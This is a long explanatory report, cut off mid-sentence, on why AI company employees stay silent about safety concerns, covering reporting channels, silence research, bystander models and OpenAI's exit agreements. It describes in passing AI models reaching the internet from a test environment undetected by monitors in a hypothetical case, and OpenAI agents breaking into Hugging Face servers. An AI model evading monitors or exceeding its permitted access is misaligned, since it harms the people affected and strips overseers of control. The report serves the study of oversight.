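# Why AI company staff hold back safety warnings, and what outside oversight can do about it

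## What counts as an internal warning, and why does AI oversight depend on it?

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in AI policy writing as frontier developers. Before a frontier developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model can, for example, break into computer networks or evade the people supervising it. Staff also use new models in their own work, often before any customer does. When something goes wrong, an employee or contractor is usually the first to know. What directors, governments and the public learn then depends on whether that person speaks up and what the listener does about it.

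An internal warning is a safety concern that someone working for a company raises with a manager, the board or an outside body, or through a company channel. It is called internal because the person raising it works for the company, even if the warning goes to someone outside. The term covers everything from an engineer's remark in a planning meeting to whistleblowing, such as the same engineer's letter to a state attorney general.

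OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is similarly broad in subject matter. It covers any good-faith concern that the company's models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include gaps in red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and departures from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for deciding when a model is safe to release. Employees don't have to be right, as long as they reasonably believe the matter needs more attention.

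### One warning, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer plans to release a model in twelve days. One of the developer's engineers is testing the monitoring software, which should raise a flag whenever the model tries to reach the open internet from a closed test environment. In 9 of 50 trials, the model reaches the internet and the software raises no flag.

The warning can be lost at this point without anyone deciding to drop it. The engineer may look only at the overall score, which is a pass, or a script may rerun failed trials and keep the better result. Either way, the company never learns of the failure, so nobody can ask about it later.

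If the engineer does see the nine misses, they must then work out whether the misses matter. The cause could be a hole in the monitoring or a mistake in the test. With only fifty trials, the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10 to 31 per cent. A careful engineer would like another week of testing, but that is more than half the time left. At this stage only the engineer can stop the warning, by deciding that the test was probably at fault. That may well be correct, but no colleague gets to check the reasoning.

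Suppose the engineer tells a manager. If the manager has the monitor repaired that day, the warning has worked and nobody outside the team needs to hear about it. But the manager may instead ask for more evidence or postpone the repair until after the release. Even a manager who passes the warning up may describe it more vaguely. For example, "nine misses in fifty, cause unknown" may become "some gaps in monitoring, under investigation", which omits the number that would have alarmed a reader.

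OpenAI prefers that most safety concerns start this way, "through normal business channels", because judging them takes a lot of context. This is reasonable because the people close to the work understand the test, but they are often also the people who promised the release date.

If the manager decides to go ahead, the engineer at OpenAI can turn to the Compliance department, by name or through an anonymous reporting line. Compliance reviews the concern with experts in the subject. They may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, which ends the matter, or they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that assesses risks and makes recommendations to leadership. Anthropic instead has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its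 services, a forum for general safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules.

OpenAI treats a safety concern differently from misconduct such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of its AI safety policies. A credible report of misconduct goes to an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved, and the company aims to update the person who reported it within 30 days. A safety concern gets a review, which the company expressly says is not a formal investigation, to establish whether the right decision makers have enough information. This design is defensible because reasonable people disagree about safety, but it means the engineer can be heard at every level and the model can still ship on time without anyone breaking a rule. Compliance, its experts and the leadership can each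 stop the warning before it reaches the board. If it does get there, the directors may see only a one-paragraph summary of the engineer's fifty trial logs.

The last step is to take the warning outside the company, where the engineer's agreements and pay become relevant. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids sharing the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Part of the engineer's pay may be vested equity, meaning shares or similar units already earned, and part may be unvested equity, which an employee loses on leaving. But the law forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a warning whose content, recipient and giver all meet the law's requirements.

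OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without first notifying the company, but it does not list journalists among them. The statement accompanying the policy adds that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, subject to the right to make protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). An engineer who goes to the press may therefore take a legal risk that they would not take by writing to the attorney general. In either case, the warning loses context because it arrives as one person's account, without the colleagues who could explain the test and sometimes without documents.

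An agency can also let a warning drop because it has too many. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs one of the best-known whistleblower programmes, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports those figures and also traces how warnings travelled in thirty well-known cases between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it.

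### Why outsiders depend on insiders

Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and rivals study it. A model that only the company's staff can use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that information about such models flows only outward, and only when the company chooses. These models can also be riskier. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which developers have trained to comply with any request, and may let them access private code or launch training runs.

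Kwon and Casper contrast this with two older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before and during testing. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but not the underlying test data, and the law has no mechanism for independent verification. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could force companies to disclose.

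In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) call on companies to disclose how far internal models are ahead of public ones, how long those models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Companies' current disclosures leave out much of this, but staff in the right teams know many of these things from their daily work.

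Companies do give some outsiders access to their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This was real scrutiny, but it happened because Anthropic agreed to it. Without such access, even the victim of an accident can see only part of what happened. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could detect the break-in by OpenAI's agents on its own servers in July 2026, but not the weeks of agent activity inside OpenAI that came before.

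The public knows even less about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. Readers can't try an unreleased model to see whether the fear is justified, so they have to weigh the sources' word against the companies'.

Many AI dangers also break no law. The engineer's nine misses in fifty violate no statute, so a prosecutor or an inspector would find no offence. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that ordinary whistleblower laws don't cover this kind of danger because most of them protect people who report violations. The three are campaigning for a new statute, but the gap they describe follows from how existing whistleblower laws work.

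Even where a law requires a company to report an incident, someone must first notice it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties in California and the European Union, lists "employee escalation" as one way a safety incident may come to light, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. OpenAI then investigates and decides whether the incident meets the legal criteria for reporting. If the employee says nothing and the monitor misses the incident, the legal duty may never take effect.

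### Who can receive a warning

A third-party evaluator, such as METR, is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety work, usually by agreement with the company. An auditor is an outside body that checks whether a company meets a set standard and reports the result. Neither can normally order a company to do anything, which is the main difference between them and a regulator.

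| Recipient | What it can do with a warning |
|---|---|
| Manager or company channel | Repair the fault, order more tests, pass the warning up or close it |
| Board | Overrule executives, and delay or stop a release |
| Third-party evaluator | Test the claim, as far as the company gives access |
| Auditor | Record that the company does not meet the standard |
| Regulator | Demand information, investigate and impose penalties, within its legal powers |
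| Legislature | Question executives in public and change the law |
| Press | Publish, without power to compel an answer |

The board is the last recipient of a warning inside the company, and it has strong powers on paper. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit corporation, reports that testimony but adds that the committee's members are part-time and that it has no publicly known dedicated staff. At Anthropic, some decisions need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this applies when the case for going ahead rests partly on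 marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose.

One warning can reach several recipients. In 2024, OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC about the company's employment and severance agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of their letter and wrote to OpenAI, concerned that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures. He could ask questions and draw attention to the agreements but had no power to void them.

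Outside recipients of warnings can be subject to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff carry out part of the official safety approval, so the official who hears a warning may be employed by the company it concerns.

### Unvoiced, overruled and punished

Public argument about AI companies tends to run together three situations that call for different remedies.

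In the first, the engineer sees the nine misses and tells nobody. The engineer may doubt the test or feel loyal to the team. The reason may also be a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished stay silent because they fear they would be. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe such an effect among their former colleagues after OpenAI dismissed the three of them in autumn 2026. They have an obvious interest in the matter, and they dispute the accounts of their conduct that were circulating. Another cause is ignorance. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, says it has evidence that many of them do not know their employer's whistleblowing policy. Nobody can count unvoiced concerns, because they leave almost no trace.

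A concern that someone voiced and a superior overruled does leave a trace. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives an example from emails that its reporters saw. Two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report to it. Overruling someone is not misconduct in itself, because a company that stopped for every concern would release nothing, and executives sometimes know things the engineer does not. It is useful to find out whether the executives had the facts and gave a reason that bears on the danger, which a deadline does not.

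Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because of a warning, and the difficulty is establishing that the warning was the cause. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The timing fits her account but does not rule out the company's explanation.

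Anti-retaliation law can help a worker whom the company punishes for raising a warning. It does little for a worker whom executives heard out and overruled, because that worker needs to take the warning to someone with the power to say no to the company. It also doesn't help a worker who has never spoken up, because there is no retaliation to prove.

Resignations and open letters give an uneven view of internal warnings. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026). Robinson's judgment deserves attention because of the position he held,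 but outsiders can't learn from it alone which tests had worried him or what answer he got. People bound by confidentiality often can't supply such details, as 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

The cases that become public are not a fair sample either. Beri and Baker drew theirs from lists of famous whistleblowers, and they acknowledge that failed reports and reports nobody made are mostly missing. They found retaliation in 57 to 67% of their cases, but that rate may not hold for an engineer who speaks up in a meeting. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers six named people from AI and big technology companies, all of whom tried internal channels first, and sixteen anonymous disclosures to journalists, which AIWI identified within one year. AIWI did not ask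 the companies for their side. No one outside the companies knows how many other warnings staff raised that year, or how often a manager fixed the problem.

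## Why do people who see a danger at work stay silent?

An employee who notices a danger has to decide whether mentioning it is worth the trouble. In the simplest model of that decision, the employee speaks if

p × V > C

Here p is the amount by which speaking up raises the chance of a better outcome, V is how much the employee values that outcome, and C is the personal loss they expect from speaking up. V may be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

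An example with invented numbers shows how the engineer whose monitoring software missed the model's escape in nine of fifty trials might decide whether to speak up. They would pay $100,000 of their own money to have the monitor repaired before the release, but they think a warning has only a 5% chance of achieving that, so speaking up is worth $5,000 to them. They also see a 4% chance of being dismissed and losing $200,000 in pay and unvested equity, which is an expected cost of $8,000. They would pay another $6,000 to avoid cooler relations with the team and a reputation for being difficult. The total expected cost of $14,000 exceeds the $5,000 benefit, so the engineer says nothing.

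| Situation | Value of speaking | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection, 5% chance of success | $5,000 | $14,000 | Silence |
| Dismissal impossible, 5% chance of success | $5,000 | $6,000 | Silence |
| No legal protection, 20% chance of success | $20,000 | $14,000 | Speaks |

This engineer would stay silent even if a law fully protected them from dismissal, because the awkwardness of speaking up alone outweighs a 5% chance of success. If their manager were known to act on one warning in five, the engineer would speak up even without the law.

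With these figures, an unprotected engineer speaks up if they put the chance of success above 14%, and a protected one speaks up if they put it above 6%. Legal protection therefore still changes the behaviour of engineers whose estimate lies between the two, but not of those who have concluded that nobody listens.

Some people would speak up out of duty, even with no hope of changing anything. The model can account for them by including the value they place on having spoken, but it then predicts less, because some value can explain almost any choice.

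### What employees keep from their managers

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. The employees were recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Of the 40, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it was important.

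People most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 mentioned. Another 14 had kept quiet about faults in how the organisation worked, and 8 about ethics or fairness. When asked why, 12 people said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 11 feared damage to relationships they relied on, and 10 thought speaking up would change nothing. A further 9 feared retaliation, and 8 did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Most people gave more than one reason.

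Milliken and colleagues propose, in an account they call speculative, that once coworkers think of someone as a troublemaker, they begin to hear that person's ordinary questions as attempts to stir things up. They leave the person out of discussions and are slower to help. The person's work and career then suffer, though no manager has decided to punish them, and an employment lawyer would struggle to identify an act of retaliation. In the invented example, this kind of harm is the $6,000 that legal protection does not remove.

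The study is small, and its volunteers were employees studying for a business degree, who may care more than most about promotion. Many of the issues they withheld were ordinary office grievances. The study is good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have for staying silent, but not of how common each reason is among, say, safety engineers.

Milliken and colleagues compare their respondents' reasoning to a calculation of expected harms and benefits, like the one above, but they think the comparison leaves out fear. Frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear, so they tend to overestimate the danger. Several respondents had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. One woman in advertising had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns". One such incident can make everyone who saw it expect worse consequences for speaking up, including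 people whose own manager would have listened.

In later research, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan also found that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment, survey of healthcare workers and survey across many industries.

### Unspoken rules

People often keep quiet without weighing whether to speak up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They first interviewed staff at a large corporation, who hesitated to offer even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then ran a survey to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they built questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped explain silence beyond what other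 measures explained.

From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blog summary of the research, lists all five. They are easiest to understand as things the engineer might believe:

- The manager identifies with the monitoring system, so criticism of it will feel like criticism of the manager.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Going over the manager's head is disloyal.
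- Nobody should embarrass the manager in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for a career.

Each of these rules is sometimes sensible. A team would get little done if everyone reported every hunch. But the rule about solid data works badly for a possible catastrophe, because the engineer may not have solid data until after the release date. An engineer who follows the rule will feel careful and professional while waiting.

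Detert and Edmondson noticed that this kind of silence may not feel like fear. In a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes, they write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". If so, promising not to retaliate will address only part of the problem, because the employee was not thinking about retaliation. Managers would have to say that they want to hear concerns employees haven't fully worked out, and then respond well when they hear one. Survey evidence leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because people who kept quiet for other reasons may later adopt a rule that excuses their silence.

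### Telling the manager what the manager already thinks

Employees who do speak up can also leave out the substance of their warning. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in a company where everyone behaves rationally and nobody wants to suppress bad news.

The company wants the engineer to investigate carefully but cannot observe how hard they work. It also has no objective measure of whether the findings are right, so it relies on the manager, who judges the findings against their own impression. That impression contains some truth, so a careful engineer's findings will match it more often than a careless one's, and rewarding agreement encourages careful work. But the engineer usually has some idea of what the manager thinks and can adjust the report to match it more closely.

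Suppose the manager believes the monitor misses about 4% of escapes, while the engineer estimates 18% from trials. If the two estimates are independent and equally reliable, the best combined estimate is 11%. But the engineer has guessed the manager's view and reports 8% to be closer to it. The manager averages 4% and 8% to get 6%, and is more confident than before because a second person roughly agrees. A manager who suspected the adjustment could try to correct for it, but would need to know how much the engineer had guessed.

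Prendergast concluded that a company may be better off giving up this kind of incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagreed, showing in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how often real employees slant their reports. Still, an annual review in which a manager rates a subordinate's judgment looks more like Prendergast's contract than like an optimal one.

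### When several people know

Usually more than one person has seen the problem. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue indicated that colleagues knew about it and were also uncomfortable raising it. When several people know, each can leave the warning to someone else, even though having more witnesses should make a warning more likely.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. Each of n observers decides whether to speak without knowing what the others will do. If at least one speaks, every observer gains b. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. A lone observer would therefore always speak. In a group, each wants someone to speak but would prefer it to be someone else.

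To solve the game, assume that all the observers behave alike and that each stays silent with probability q. Speaking gives a certain b − c. Silence gives b unless all the other n − 1 observers are silent too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so silence is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two options must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives

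qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Diekmann (1993) restates this result. The chance that nobody speaks is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The figures below assume that an observer who speaks loses a fifth of what each observer stands to gain.

| Observers | Chance that a given observer speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
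| 50 | 3% | 19% |

In this example, the chance that nobody speaks never exceeds 20%, however large the group becomes. Each person's chance of speaking changes more, falling from near certainty to very low as the group grows. The observers gain nothing by holding back, since in equilibrium each expects b − c, the same as they would get by speaking every time.

People are even less likely to speak up if they believe warnings are futile. If the observers think management will ignore half of all warnings, however many people give them, the expected benefit of a warning falls by half. The harm to the person who speaks up then rises from one-fifth to two-fifths of that benefit. With ten observers, this raises the chance that nobody speaks from 17% to 36%.

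The game also has solutions in which one particular observer speaks and the rest stay silent, but the group can rarely reach one without coordination. A company can provide that coordination by naming the person who must report a failed test, so that person can no longer assume a colleague will do it.

Diekmann had in mind an experiment that Darley and Latané ran on psychology students at New York University and reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with recordings that seemed to be other students. One of these supposed students then seemed to have a severe seizure, choking and asking for help. The experimenters timed how long the real student took to leave the room and report it, stopping after six minutes. The main comparison involved 52 women. Some believed that only they could hear the victim, while others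 believed that one or four other people were also listening.

Of the 13 women who thought they were the only witness, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's microphone cut off, compared with 62% of the 26 who thought there was one other witness and 31% of the 13 who thought there were four others. Everyone in the first group eventually went for help, but five of the 13 in the last group never did. Many of the students who didn't report the seizure were still concerned about the victim. Their hands trembled and they asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané believed that they were still trying to decide what to do. Students who had heard other voices said that other people's presence hadn't affected what they did. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people why they kept quiet.

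But the victim needs only one witness to help. Darley and Latané give a formula for the chance that at least one will, assuming that witnesses act independently. Applied to their figures, it gives an 85% chance that someone reports the seizure before the microphone cuts off with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five. By this estimate, the larger group was no more likely to stay completely silent, although it was slower at first. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone witnesses had gone for help, while nobody who believed there were five witnesses had done so.

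This is a problem for the volunteer's dilemma, which predicts that total silence becomes more likely as the group grows. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that the prediction holds even if only one of the volunteers has to do the job. However, *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* argues that the prediction lacks empirical support, and offers some evidence that a model with imperfectly rational players fits behaviour better. The prediction can also reverse if people who speak together share the burden, so that each bears much less of it than a lone speaker would. The 13 AI company insiders who wrote an open letter in 2024 may have benefited from this.

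The finding about individuals is therefore firmer than the one about groups, but even it needs care when applied to an office. The seizure lasted two minutes, and a student could report it by walking down the corridor. A fault in a monitoring system can remain for months, which gives people more time to speak up but also more time to get used to it. Office workers can also talk to one another, which the students could not do. In the cases Milliken and colleagues heard about, people sometimes learned from such talk that silence was normal.

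### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

The largest body of evidence here on people who did speak up comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they searched the press, finding about 800 articles on average, to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. The frauds are "alleged" because nearly all such suits settle without an admission of guilt.

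In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees had the advantage of learning about the fraud through their normal work. Dyck and colleagues point out that hardly any fraud can take place without several employees knowing. If so, 17% is low, and most of the people who knew said nothing in public.

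Those who spoke paid for it. Among the employees whose names became known, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. Many also had to change industry, and some moved town to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said that "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again". The percentage rests on few people, however. The study found 27 employee cases, and in 37% of them the employee stayed anonymous, which leaves about 17 named individuals. (The paper's introduction puts the anonymous share at 45%.)

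About three in ten of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not establish whether their employers had fired them for raising the problem internally, or whether they had gone public in revenge for a dismissal they thought unfair.

The study includes a rough test of legal protection. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required listed companies to give staff a confidential way to report accounting concerns and strengthened protection against dismissal. If fear of dismissal had been the main obstacle, employees should have exposed a larger share of frauds afterwards. Instead, the share they exposed fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to someone who is shunned by colleagues and no longer promoted, and that job protection is worth nothing if the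 company goes bankrupt.

This is weak support for the idea that protection alone does little. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, so the other groups' combined share had to fall. If those groups' shares had all shrunk in proportion, the employees' share would have dropped to between 14% and 15% with no change in their behaviour. The remaining difference amounts to a case or two. Money was more clearly associated with speaking up. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where informants can often claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries.

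All these figures describe people who spoke, so they are a poor guide for someone still deciding whether to speak. Dyck and colleagues warn that they cannot observe "the dog that did not bark", meaning the employees who stayed silent. The employees in their sample presumably thought speaking was worth the risk, while those with more to lose kept quiet. The recorded losses may therefore understate what the silent employees would have faced.

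The bias is probably in the opposite direction for warnings given to a manager, as it is in Beri and Baker's famous cases. If an employee mentions a false entry in the accounts and the finance director promptly corrects it, no shareholder sues and the case never enters the sample.

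## How do pay and contracts make it costly to speak out at AI companies?

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity and can keep some control over it long after granting it. According to Business Insider, workers at technology start-ups usually accept a lower starting salary in return for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds.

The shares usually vest in stages. Suppose the engineer whose monitoring software missed nine escapes in fifty has a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. After two years, the engineer has earned $1 million and would lose the other $1 million if they resigned or were fired. Many grants also have a "cliff", an initial period when nothing vests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports a six-month cliff at Anthropic.

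Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy workers' shares on terms it sets. CNBC found that in at least two of OpenAI's offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of shares each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*, 2024). Under those limits, an employee with $6 million in vested shares could sell them all in one offer, but would need three offers after leaving.

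OpenAI's documents also allowed it to buy back a former employee's shares at any time for their "Fair Market Value". This worried former staff because they had reported the fair market value of each new grant to the US tax authorities as $0. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

| When | What the company may be able to do | What the worker could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first vesting date | Dismiss the worker | The whole grant |
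| While the grant is vesting | Dismiss the worker | The unvested part |
| On leaving | Demand a signature on an exit agreement | Under OpenAI's 2024 terms, the vested part as well |
| After leaving a private company | Limit sales or buy the shares back | The chance to sell, and any later rise in value |

A stock market listing lets staff sell their shares publicly, but insiders usually accept a lock-up first, a period during which they may not sell. Anthropic's shares had no public market until the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* describes a plan to let existing holders sell some shares in the listing itself, combined with longer lock-ups than usual. The preliminary prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did include shares from existing holders,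 but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still had billions of shares locked up two days after trading began.

The share price opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed that Friday at $88.30. An employee's 20,000 locked-up shares would have fallen in value from $2.23 million to about $1.77 million while the employee was unable to sell any. That employee and all their colleagues have a reason not to say anything in public that could lower the price further. Once the lock-up ends, the company no longer decides who may sell vested shares and when, so it loses one of its main ways to pressure former employees.

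### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put at risk equity that workers had already earned. According to the papers OpenAI (2024) sent one departing employee, vesting would stop on the last day of work. To keep any units (OpenAI's equivalent of shares) that had already vested, the employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days. The employee would receive nothing else in return for signing.

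In the release, the employee promised, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The word "disparaging" matters most because it can cover true statements. The employee also gave up many legal claims, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allows.

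Another paragraph required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but would be liable if any of them told someone else. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes would go to private arbitration instead of open court.

The release let the employee give information to any state or federal agency and take part in an agency's investigation. It mainly prevented public criticism, including through the press.

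Some people also had much less than 60 days to decide. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. She wrote, as quoted by Willison (2024), that it barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed would breach it. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that he had not known this was happening. According to Business Insider, Vox then published incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed the papers, which gave the company sweeping powers, in April 2023. His signature shows that he could have known about those powers, but not that he had read the passages or knew how staff were using them in exit negotiations. Jason Kwon's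 name was on the exit letter as general counsel, and the letter stated the 60-day condition plainly.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). The company said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause bound both sides. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and that Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused to people who had worked hard for the company.

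The exception for mutual promises mattered most for senior people. Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said it covered OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, many of whom had come from OpenAI. If she was right, some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI's safety work were still bound by their promises.

The releases also varied in wording. Some former employees received a notice that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Beth Barnes of the evaluator METR, who had signed such an agreement when she left OpenAI, questioned the legal status of an email like this, because the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was told he was free to criticise the company but thought he was still forbidden to mention the agreement that had stopped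 him. He stayed quiet until he had asked for and received permission to disclose it.

### Why an unused threat can work

OpenAI's statement that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the threat of doing so kept people quiet. If every former employee signed and then said nothing critical, OpenAI would have had no breach to punish. Its record would look the same if nobody had taken the threat seriously.

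In the cost-benefit model of silence, the threat of losing vested equity raises the expected cost of speaking even when enforcement is unlikely. Suppose a former employee has $1 million in vested units and thinks there is a 2% chance that OpenAI would take them in response to a critical article. The expected loss is $20,000, before any legal costs. Few people would pay that much to publish an article, especially if they doubt it will change anything.

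Secrecy made the risk harder to estimate. According to OpenAI, people who had not signed kept their units, which would have been very useful to know for someone with a week left to decide. But those who had signed could not openly compare terms with anyone, and a lawyer advising one departing employee would have had only the documents to rely on. California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

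Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made clear that he would lose his vested equity if he did not sign within 60 days. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more to them than the equity, and he refused. OpenAI later confirmed that it would not cancel his or anyone else's vested equity. It did so in a May memo, probably before his 60 days had run out, so his case does not show what the company would have done without the publicity.

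Barnes, by contrast, could not recall the financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, and she had assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She had already sold her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with her work at METR. Signing probably did make her somewhat more careful, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her agreements. She thought that confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies each held back more criticism than non-disparagement clauses did, since a company can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who work there.

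Kokotajlo and Barnes are only two cases, and both eventually spoke in public. Former employees whom the agreement silenced completely would be much harder to find.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. SEC rules forbid contracts that hinder people from reporting to the agency. The complaint became public in July. Their law firm, Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto, listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

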